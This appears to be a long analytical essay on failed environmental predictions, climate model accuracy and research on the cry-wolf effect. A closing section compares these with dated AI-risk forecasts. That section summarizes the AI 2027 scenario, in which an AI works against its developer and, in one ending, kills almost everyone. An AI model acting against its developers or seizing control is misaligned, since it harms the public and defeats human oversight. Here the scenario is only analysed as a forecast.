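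The dispute resumed eight months after Paul Ehrlich's death, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the tribute called him a visionary but gave only one paragraph to his most influential book, and that it put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She contrasted him with Stephen Hawking, the subject of an earlier tribute in the same journal, who made a prediction about merging black holes in 1971 that physicists confirmed in 2025. She was angrier that the tribute left out Ehrlich's support for compulsory sterilization. Demsas exaggerated his part in India's sterilization campaign, but she was right that a scientific journal should have dealt with his forecasts directly, because they had made him famous.

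A few climate warnings also have a real connection to the population forecasts. Ehrlich wrote about the greenhouse effect in *The Population Bomb*, though he said that nobody could yet predict the overall result of polluting the air. In *The Machinery of Nature* (1986), he cited Holdren for the possibility that famines caused by carbon dioxide could kill a billion people before 2020. When a senator raised this at Holdren's confirmation hearing in 2009, Holdren replied, "I wouldn't have called it a prediction then," and added that he thought it unlikely. He was correct that a possibility is not a prediction, but neither man had given odds, so readers in 1986 could not tell how likely the famines were supposed to be. Nothing like them had happened by the end of 2020.

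Lasee was wrong to claim that all of Ehrlich's predictions of doom failed. In 1995 Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider offered to bet that the next decade would be warmer, with more carbon dioxide in the air, and both predictions came true.

### How common the argument is

Several groups of researchers have used computers to classify what opponents of climate policy write. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) did the largest such study up to that time, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*. They collected everything on the climate that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers labelled a sample of paragraphs by the claim each one made, and a language model trained on those labels classified the other 4.6 million. The model labelled 515,005 of these, about one in nine, as making a claim against climate science or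 policy. A claim about a failed prediction would normally fall under "Climate movement is unreliable", a category that covers charges of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy, corruption and conspiracy.

Such charges became more frequent in the think tanks' output from 2005. They peaked around the release of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, then reached a higher peak in late 2009, when someone stole and published thousands of emails from climate scientists. Attacks on scientists and their science made up the largest share of the blogs' claims throughout the period, although that share has been falling.

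Two later studies applied similar methods to other kinds of text. In *Hierarchical machine learning models can identify stimuli of climate change misinformation* (2024), Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues classified tweets. Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate denial, summarizes their results. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026), Coan, Malla and colleagues analyzed speech in the US Congress. For *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025), Jacques and Dunlap read books themselves instead of using a computer.

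| | Material | Attacks on climate scientists and campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Coan and colleagues, 2021 | 255,449 documents from think tanks and blogs, 1998–2020 | More common than attacks on the science at think tanks, about equally common on blogs |
| Rojas and colleagues, 2024 | Five million tweets from six months of 2022 | Over half of all contrarian claims |
| Jacques and Dunlap, 2025 | 108 books published up to 2010 | A theme running through the books, with environmentalists as enemies of freedom and progress |
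| Coan and colleagues, 2026 | 110,837 paragraphs about climate from speeches in Congress, 1994–2024 | Much less common than complaints about cost, which made up a third of claims; charges of alarmism rose sharply in 2009 |

None of these studies counted failed predictions separately from the other charges, so they show only that the broader group of arguments is very common, especially online. The counts are also rough. In tests, the 2021 model found 61% of the paragraphs that attacked the movement, and 78% of the paragraphs it picked out were actual attacks. At those rates, it would report only about four-fifths (0.61 ÷ 0.78) as many attacks as there were. The volunteers who trained it were hardly neutral, since they came from Skeptical Science, though they didn't know who had written each paragraph. In trials, the average volunteer recognized only half of the paragraphs that contained no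 contrarian claim. The researchers reduced the problem by having at least three people read each paragraph and taking the majority view.

Members of Congress, who had to persuade others to vote against particular bills, talked mainly about jobs and prices. Old forecasts appear to be more useful for discrediting a movement than for arguing over a policy. Williams (2019) tried to use them for both in *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, asking readers how many taxes and restrictions they would have supported at the time to avoid disasters that never happened.

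### Checking the lists

The best-known list is the CEI's, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled from old newspaper cuttings. The Washington Times (2019) repeated their main finding, that none of the apocalyptic predictions whose dates had passed had come true. Other lists are still growing, including Watts Up With That?'s *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline*, a permanent page on a popular sceptical site that arranges entries by year from 1960.

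Many of the entries on the CEI list are fair. They include a 1967 newspaper report of Ehrlich's forecast of dire famine by 1975, and a 1988 report that the sea might completely cover the Maldives within 30 years. The list also quotes a British climate scientist who said in 2000 that within a few years snow would become "a very rare and exciting event", but heavy snow disrupted much of Britain in 2010.

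The quotations are mostly genuine, but the people who compile and copy them often change their meaning. In 1969 Ehrlich told the *New York Times* that "unless we're extremely lucky" everybody would disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years. The CEI heading above this clipping omits the condition about luck. Details also change as writers copy from one another. Williams (2017), in *Here's How Wrong Past Environmental Predictions Have Been*, cited *The Progressive* for a forecast of 100 to 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bailey had found it in the women's magazine *Mademoiselle*. Williams also quoted the biologist George Wald's 1970 warning that civilization would end within 15 or 30 years "unless immediate action is taken". That warning was conditional, and governments did take some action, including the American Clean Air Act that year, though surely less than Wald wanted.

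A more serious mistake is to confuse the deadline for preventing a disaster with the date of the disaster. In 1989 a UN official, Noel Brown, told the Associated Press that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the world did not reverse global warming by 2000. He meant that it would be too late to prevent the flooding after 2000, not that the flooding would have happened by then. At the United Nations in 2025, Trump said the official had predicted that nations could vanish "within a decade". Brown's claim is still hard to test because the sea responds to warming over centuries. He does deserve some criticism for choosing 2000 as the deadline without good grounds.

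Some predictions on the CEI list were not yet due, including one ice age dated to 2020 or 2030 and another dated to 2070, although Ebell and Milloy claimed only that every prediction already due had failed. Critics also sometimes presented one forecast as two. The Washington Examiner's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* cites Al Gore's 2009 prediction of an ice-free North Pole within five years and a Navy scientist's 2013 prediction that the Arctic's summer ice would be gone by 2016. Both came from the work of Wieslaw Maslowski of the Naval Postgraduate School. Gore had said there was a 75% chance of an ice-free summer within five to seven years, and Maslowski said he did not know where Gore got that figure. Maslowski's forecast was still a bad one, since more than 4 million square kilometres of ice remained in September 2016 and most of his colleagues had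 expected the ice to last for decades.

The CEI list of failed predictions even includes a 1974 warning about the ozone layer that was correct. Chemicals from spray cans and refrigerators did thin the layer, and it began to recover after governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* concedes that some predictions of that period rested on faulty logic, but argues that others failed because people heeded them. That explanation fits ozone and smog in American cities, but not famine, since hardly anyone did what Ehrlich recommended.

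### The ice age of the 1970s

"Global cooling" is on nearly every list of failed predictions, and The Federalist put it first. Critics who use it usually claim that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed that an ice age was coming, then switched to predicting warming. If that were true, it would be a much better argument than any about Ehrlich, because the failed forecast would come from the same science as the present warning.

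Average temperatures had fallen slightly since the 1940s, mainly in the northern hemisphere. Some scientists blamed dust and smoke, which reflect sunlight, while others expected warming from carbon dioxide to outweigh the cooling eventually. Geologists were also learning that changes in the earth's orbit cause ice ages, so another was due within some thousands of years.

To find out what most scientists expected, Peterson and colleagues searched journals published from 1965 to 1979 for papers on how the climate might change over the following decades or century. They also counted how often other researchers had cited each paper.

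| Papers pointing to | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neither, or both | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Cooling papers outnumbered warming ones only in 1971, by two to none. One of those two, by S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, estimated that quadrupling the dust and smoke in the air might start an ice age. It led to a *Washington Post* story that July, the source of the CEI's entry for 2020 or 2030. Other scientists soon found mistakes in the paper. Schneider acknowledged some of them, and by 1975 he was publishing evidence for warming. Critics rightly complain that Ehrlich never admitted he was wrong, but they sometimes treat Schneider's change of mind as a scandal.

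The survey's weakness is that its table shows which influence scientists were studying as much as what they expected to happen. Peterson and colleagues counted a paper under warming if it calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, even if its author did not forecast the combined effect of all influences. They treated papers on dust the same way. However, a 1977 survey of 24 leading climatologists supports their finding. The climatologists, surveyed after a bitter American winter, tended to expect slight warming.

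The belief in a scientific consensus on cooling comes mostly from magazines. *Newsweek* ran a story called "The Cooling World" in 1975, but none of the four scientists it named made a forecast. The same year, the *New York Times* printed one headline about a possible major cooling and another about a warming trend. A popular book, *The Cooling* (1976), warned that cold could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. A list of failed predictions could fairly quote that book as an example of alarmism, but not as evidence of what scientists thought.

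Critics have also shortened quotations. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be coming to an end, "leading into the next glacial age". He left out that this age was some 20,000 years away, and he left out the next sentence, in which the board said it was possible, or even likely, that human interference had already put the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe later repeated the shortened version in the Senate. Trump told the United Nations that people had feared global cooling in the 1920s and 1930s, but the world was warming at the time, and the first analysis to show it appeared in 1938.

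### What climate models got right

The best reply to the critics is to check what climate scientists forecast. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures through 2017. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

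A projection can miss because its authors misunderstood the climate, or because they guessed wrongly how much people would pollute. To separate the two, they divided the warming in each projection by the increase in what climate scientists call forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

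implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected that forcing would rise by 2 watts per square meter and temperature by 1°C, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and temperature by 0.5°C. Both the model and the real world imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, so the model's error came from overestimating pollution. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. In 1977, William Nordhaus, who had attacked World3 for ignoring data, projected too much warming but about the right amount per doubling. Rasool and Schneider's projection was one of the three that still failed, because their model responded too weakly to carbon dioxide.

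Critics cite James Hansen's 1988 projections more often than any others. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, projected about 50% more warming than occurred, mainly because he expected more methane and ozone-depleting chemicals than there turned out to be. Governments were already restricting those chemicals when he published.

The test is fairly lenient, because temperatures vary from year to year and a short record can rule out few projections. But the projections erred in both directions, whereas forecasters who exaggerate for effect would err mostly on the high side. These projections have been far more accurate than Ehrlich's forecasts or the main run of *Beyond the Limits*.

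These projections also cover only temperature, so they provide no evidence for predictions that warming will starve a billion people or destroy civilization, which depend on how well people adapt. Some of the most alarming studies of damage also started from a scenario that assumed a huge expansion of coal. In *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse*, the British campaign group Net Zero Watch welcomes a formal judgement that this scenario is implausible, and notes that sceptics had objected to it since 2014. The sceptics were right to object. Studying an extreme assumption is legitimate, but many researchers and journalists called the scenario "business as usual", which turned a projection into a prediction. Zeke Hausfather, the lead author of the study of past models, made the same criticism in *Nature* in 2020.

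### New dates to quote

Campaigners kept making new predictions that critics could quote. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of a climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 had expired by the end of 2020, all without the catastrophe, and 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty about the date. Only 11 of the predictions were made before 2000. Those placed the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, compared with 21 years for the 68 later ones.

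The failure of all 48 expired predictions is less damning than it sounds. As David Rode and Paul Fischbeck point out, people can observe the outcome of a prediction of the end of the world only if it fails. Short deadlines also expire first, so the 48 probably include a disproportionate share of the most reckless forecasts. Others were deadlines for action, like Noel Brown's. In March 2009 Prince Charles gave the world 100 months, until July 2017, to avoid irretrievable damage. He later extended this by decades, and in 2019 said that the next 18 months would be decisive. One can defend each of these as a conditional warning, but when someone keeps moving the point of no return, listeners have good reason to doubt that it exists.

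Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for other people. Forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty produced more search results online, so somebody who follows the subject casually will see the least careful forecasts most often, and may reasonably but wrongly take them for the view of climate scientists. Rode and Fischbeck recommend that scientists make frequent, modest, short-term forecasts so that people can see how accurate the forecasts are.

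In June 2018, before she was famous, Greta Thunberg shared an article on Twitter with a line saying that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The article had misreported an atmospheric chemist's remarks about Arctic ice. She later deleted the post, and in 2023 critics circulated copies of it as proof that she had predicted the world would end that year.

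## Whether failed predictions make people stop listening

People who collect failed predictions expect them to make others doubt the next warning, and many people who give warnings fear the same. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. But people could stop trusting someone who raised false alarms and still trust others who give warnings. They might also act on that person's next warning despite their doubts, because the danger would be serious if it were real. Researchers know a fair amount about how false alarms affect trust in the person who raised them and whether people act on later warnings. They know very little about how false alarms affect trust in others who give warnings, which is the question that matters most to climate scientists, who did not make Ehrlich's forecasts.

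### False alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. In *Cry Wolf* (1984) he reported that they showed less fear the second time. Less fear does not necessarily mean less action, though, because people can take shelter calmly.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured whether people act on unreliable alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were real. Most students' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were real. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will miss about three-quarters of the real ones.

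*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the most useful experiment for judging warnings, which LeClerc had already described in full in his dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not salt and the road froze, they lost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

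A computer advised most of the students to use salt once the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10% for some and 20, 30 or 40% for others. Half of the advised groups also saw the chance of freezing. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6, and LeClerc analysed the answers of 354 of them.

| Computer advises salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, advice only | Trust, with the chance shown |
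|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Fewer false alarms went with more trust, but the differences were small. Students followed the advice most closely when the computer warned at a 20 or 30% chance of freezing. At 40% it missed most of the freezing nights, and they paid no more attention to it than if it had said nothing. Warning at 20% was the best possible advice, yet nearly two-thirds of those warnings were false alarms. When a precaution is cheap and the potential loss is large, a forecaster who warns at the right times will usually be wrong, so a long list of false alarms does not by itself show that somebody warns too often.

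Showing students the chance of freezing worked better than cutting false alarms. Among students whose computer warned at a 20% chance, those who saw the chance followed the advice more and made better decisions, which reduced their expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. They also trusted the advice more, though that difference could more easily have been luck. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, decisions or how closely students followed the advice. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the higher threshold only reduced the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%.

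### Tornado warnings

US tornado warnings can be used to test whether false alarms put lives at risk, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

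These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people ignored warnings, and did not observe anyone doing so. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways they did not measure. They calculated that warning less often would not by itself save lives, because the benefit of fewer false alarms would about equal the harm from missing more tornadoes. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, this gave residents less time to take cover, though Simmons still saw merit in it.

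For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. The researchers estimated that each ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. But they studied only 17 weather events, nearly all in different counties, so the 804 respondents had fewer than 20 different false-alarm rates among them, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result.

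*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the American southeast and found that neither the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person reported taking action. However, the study had few places with accurate warnings for comparison. About 30% of the people lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, and the average false-alarm rate was about 87%.

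Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods also found little or no effect. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricane evacuations suggesting that most people who leave home unnecessarily will leave again next time. In the southeastern surveys, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38% agreed that they would second-guess it. People are poor judges of their own future behaviour, but respondents also reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning.

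### Why people misjudge the false-alarm rate

People in the southeastern surveys guessed, on average, that 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, less than half the true rate. In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true rate was above 50% in most areas. The guesses did not rise reliably with the true rate in either study.

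People may not know how many warnings were false, partly because the National Weather Service does not announce false alarms afterwards or send people the yearly figures. People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor's team asked for a definition, 41% described a justified warning of something that then did not happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and 7% thought of siren tests and faults. People may not count a tornado warning as a false alarm if a violent storm made it reasonable, even though no tornado formed.

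Trust also affects how common people think false alarms are. Those who trusted their local forecasters thought they were rarer, whatever the records showed. This makes it hard to interpret studies that ask people about accuracy and trust at the same time. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the warnings were often wrong trusted the Weather Service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. Some of them may have distrusted it first and then assumed that it made mistakes. But Ripberger's team also compared people's impressions with the records and found that real errors partly explained those impressions.

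People would not need to know the false-alarm rate for it to change their behaviour. Someone who has gone to the cellar for several false alarms may go more slowly the next time, even without having counted them.

### People can tire of true alarms too

In 2022 Ukraine introduced a smartphone app to warn of Russian attacks. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million phones after more than 3,000 alerts. In the first months people moved quickly when an alert sounded, but by late summer they moved much less. Altitude data from the phones showed that they had not switched to sheltering underground, and the response faded even where the alerts were more accurate. It was weakest where people had spent the most time under recent alerts. Van Dijcke's team called this alert fatigue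 and estimated that 8 to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

Anyone who repeats a warning for years could find that people stop listening, even if the danger is real and the warning accurate. This loss of attention can be reversed. People responded nearly twice as strongly to ordinary alerts on days when the government sent a special nationwide message about Russian operations.

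A single mistake seems to do less damage. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and sent its first public alert, which reached more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most were still willing to follow earthquake warnings, though they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. Openness about a mistake may also help. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent because this can reduce scepticism and build trust.

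### Whether doubt spreads to other people

A person who hears a false tornado warning knows who gave it, learns within the hour that nothing happened, and will hear from the same agency again. Forecasts of famine or collapse are different. Ehrlich's readers had to wait ten years to see whether he was right, and most of them could do little to protect themselves in the meantime. Most people who know of his failure today learned of it from a critic, who usually cited it as a reason to doubt someone else.

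Few experiments have tested whether that conclusion persuades anyone. One of the closest is a set of five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections, which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran in 2020 with more than 6,000 Americans. In the short term, playing down the uncertainty in a projection raised support for relying on science. When participants learned that projections had since been reversed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell. A failed forecast can therefore reduce trust in science more broadly, not just in the forecaster, at least in the short term. Criticism from Democratic politicians also did more damage than criticism from Republicans, probably because people did not expect it.

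An experiment on internet searches, *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, provides evidence to the contrary. Participants rated the trustworthiness of results on a page that might include false ones. The false results did not lower trust in the accurate ones, but a banner warning about the reputation of sources lowered it from an average rating of 2.72 to 2.47. Search results are very different from famine forecasts, but if people respond to both in similar ways, a critic who tells them to distrust a whole group may do more harm than the original mistake.

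No published experiment seems to have asked people to read about a failed warning of environmental collapse and then judge a different person's warning about AI. There is little evidence even on what raises trust in climate scientists, according to the plan for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026).

Surveys show no general collapse of trust. According to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, 72% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. Between those years, critics publicized the emails stolen from climate scientists in 2009 and the errors found in an IPCC report far more widely than anything about Ehrlich. Anthony Leiserowitz and his colleagues at Yale found that the stolen emails did reduce some people's trust, mostly among those with conservative or strongly individualistic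 views. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* surveyed 71,922 people and found that most people in most countries trusted scientists.

Lower trust may also change behaviour less than one would expect. In the experiments in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, people who trusted science more were much more willing to protect themselves in a pandemic, but raising or lowering their trust did not change their intentions. Perhaps something else, such as their politics or general caution, affects both their trust and their willingness to protect themselves.

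### Whether the 1970s cost environmentalists their audience

The failed forecasts do not seem to have driven Americans away from the environmental movement, since support for environmental spending rose during the 1980s as the predicted dates passed. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1973 whether the country spends too little on the environment. The share who said yes fell from about 60% in 1973 to about half in 1980, after a decade of inflation and high oil prices, then rose to above 70% by 1990. By then Ehrlich's famines had not happened and his 1985 deadline for the end had passed, and he lost the bet that autumn.

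Politicians did not stop listening either. In the 1988 election campaign George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to use the power of the White House against the greenhouse effect. In 1990 he signed a major expansion of the Clean Air Act, which had passed with large majorities from both parties, and in 1992 the Senate approved the first climate treaty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty like the one then under negotiation in Kyoto, but its stated reasons were the cost to the American economy and the exemption of poorer countries.

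Public opinion on climate change divided later. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans thought so. The poll question closest to the critics' complaint was Gallup's on whether news reports exaggerated the seriousness of global warming. About 31% of Americans said they did in 1997, and 48% in 2010. In 2009, about two-thirds of Republicans and one-fifth of Democrats said so.

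The gap between Democrats and Republicans continued to grow. In 2022, 78% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that climate change was a major threat, up from 58% a decade earlier, according to The Journalist's Resource. The share of Republicans who said so was 23%, almost the same as before. Democrats became more worried even though many climate deadlines passed during that decade without the predicted catastrophe.

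In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tried to explain why public concern about climate change rose and fell. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of concern and compared it with the weather, scientific publications, news coverage, the economy and the behaviour of politicians. Party leaders' statements and votes, along with the economy, had the most effect. Extreme weather had no detectable effect, and new science had very little. They did not measure how often people heard about failed predictions, so their study does not rule out an effect from those.

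Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's closer study of party leaders found that, for most of the period from the 1980s to 2014, climate news quoted far more Democrats than Republicans, and Republican voters moved away from the Democrats' position. If that is right, Al Gore put Republicans off climate policy more because he was a Democrat than because he misquoted a forecast about Arctic ice.

There is some evidence from other countries that politics matters. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) used the 68-country survey to compare trust in climate scientists with trust in scientists generally. In some countries, people on the right were especially suspicious of climate scientists, which Ghasemi attributed, in remarks reported by Carbon News, to decades of organized campaigning by conservative politicians and fossil fuel interests.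 But in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted climate scientists more than other people did. Ghasemi thought the attitudes of political leaders might explain the difference. The famine forecasts were about the whole world, so their failure cannot easily explain why conservatives are suspicious in one country and not in another, though American critics have publicized it more than critics elsewhere.

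### Warnings that outlived their dates

The fear of nuclear war outlasted at least one famous failed prediction. In 1960 C. P. Snow, who later worried about famine as well, told American scientists that unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The arms race continued, and the ten years passed without a nuclear attack or accidental nuclear explosion. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and probably few of them were thinking about Snow's prediction. The Soviet Union and the United States were building new missiles, and President Reagan's officials had talked about surviving a nuclear war. Concern faded when the Cold War ended and returned after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. People seem to have responded to events rather than to whether earlier forecasts had been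 right.

It probably helps that nobody doubts nuclear bombs exist and could kill millions of people, so a missed date raises questions only about the timing. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has also avoided dates. Its Doomsday Clock has been set at two minutes to midnight or closer since 2018, but midnight isn't tied to a particular year.

Swine flu is a less encouraging case. In 2009 the French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new strain of influenza, but fewer than six million people took it. The pandemic turned out much milder than officials had feared. The following winter, ordinary flu vaccination among people entitled to a free vaccine fell from about 60% to about 52%. The false alarm is not the only possible cause, because the French had also argued bitterly over the new vaccine's cost and side effects. But the drop is consistent with a cry-wolf effect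 in which a false alarm makes people less likely to act on a different warning.

Concern has survived some failed predictions and faded after others. To learn how often it survives, historians would need a list of movements chosen without regard to how they fared, including those that lost their audience and are now largely forgotten, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

### Cause or excuse?

Old forecasts may be popular among critics because their failure convinced people that environmentalists could not be trusted, or because people already opposed to taxes and regulation found the failures useful. For the general public, the polls favour the second explanation. The best-known forecasts had failed by 1990, when support for environmental spending was high in both parties. Republicans turned against climate policy later, after their leaders did, so the earlier failures alone cannot explain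 the change.

Conservative think tanks attacked the climate movement as unreliable more often after 2005, and the number of Americans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose at around the same time. The critics may have persuaded some of these people, or both groups may have been reacting to Gore's film and the prospect of a climate law. The failed predictions may also have convinced a few writers and politicians, who then convinced Republican voters. In that case, a study of public opinion would attribute the change to party leaders and miss Ehrlich's part in it. An argument that converts nobody can also keep people from changing their minds, which would fit the Republican figure that stayed near 23% for ten years.

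An experiment could help show whether failed predictions cause disbelief or only serve as an excuse for it. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. One would read a list of failed predictions of disaster, another would read a list of failed reassurances, such as Simon and Kahn's 1984 statement that there were no signs of threatening climate change, and the third would read something unrelated. A month later, they would ask everyone how much they trusted climate scientists and which policies they supported. If failures cause disbelief, the first list should lower trust even among Democrats and people with no strong opinion, and the second should lower trust in people who say there is nothing to worry about. If readers hold failures only against the side they already dislike, they are using the failures as an excuse.

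Surveys that return to the same people over several years would also help, because they could show whether people hear about the failed predictions before or after they become sceptical. Another test would come if Republican leaders supported strong climate policy again. If Republican voters then followed their leaders, Ehrlich's failures could not have been what was holding them back, because his record would not have changed.

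## Dated predictions about AI and how they have fared

AI risk advocates have given critics much less to quote than Ehrlich did. They have published many dated predictions, but most are about what AI will be able to do, often with probabilities attached. Some advocates also give dates by which they think AI might kill everyone, nearly all of which are still in the future. Their forecasts of AI's abilities now have a limited track record, and since early 2025 most forecasters, whether or not they are advocates, have underestimated those abilities more often than they have overestimated them.

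### Ability, catastrophe and action

A date in a statement about AI may be when AI will reach some ability, when a catastrophe will follow, or the last moment to prevent one. People often confuse these, as critics of Noel Brown did when they treated his deadline for stopping global warming as a prediction of when flooding would happen.

In February 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by around early 2027. AGI means AI that can do roughly everything a capable person can do with their mind. He expected to need his money within three years, "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI".

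Statements about catastrophe tend to be vaguer. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that children conceived in 2022 had a "fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them will start in about the autumn of 2028. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), a Pessimists Archive article comparing him to Ehrlich, put the word "only" before the quotation. Yudkowsky clearly meant that many of these children might die, but a fair chance could be 40% or 80%, and he would not be wrong if they all lived to start kindergarten.

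In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had trained AI models, and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Coxon was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, backed him up and put the probability at more than 10% over the next decade. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, seems to have attributed Hubinger's ten-year period to Coxon, and the headline leaves out the probability. In 2037 that headline could be quoted as a failed prediction, even though survival is the likelier outcome if the risk is not far above 10%.

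In November 2020, Kokotajlo wrote that he had "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030", meaning the time after which people trying to reduce the risk from AI could no longer make much difference. That point might come years before any disaster, or even before AGI. But when his group later compiled his past forecasts, it listed this one as a median date for AGI, so even careful forecasters sometimes confuse these dates.

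### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario of the next few years, and it contains all three kinds of date. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and AI research by the summer, and it is far more capable than any human by the end of the year. In September 2027 the leading company finds evidence that its AI is working against it, and in October the company has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company carries on, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other the company slows down, and a small group of people stays in control.

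About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, according to the podcast of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, whose host described the scenario as a path to "AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030". Most people remember it that way. Ehrlich said that his own scenarios were not predictions. By contrast, co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that *AI 2027* tried to depict what he and his co-authors thought most likely on the main points, including the timing. They also filled in details that they knew were individually improbable, such as the particular goals that their AI ends up with, which he recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

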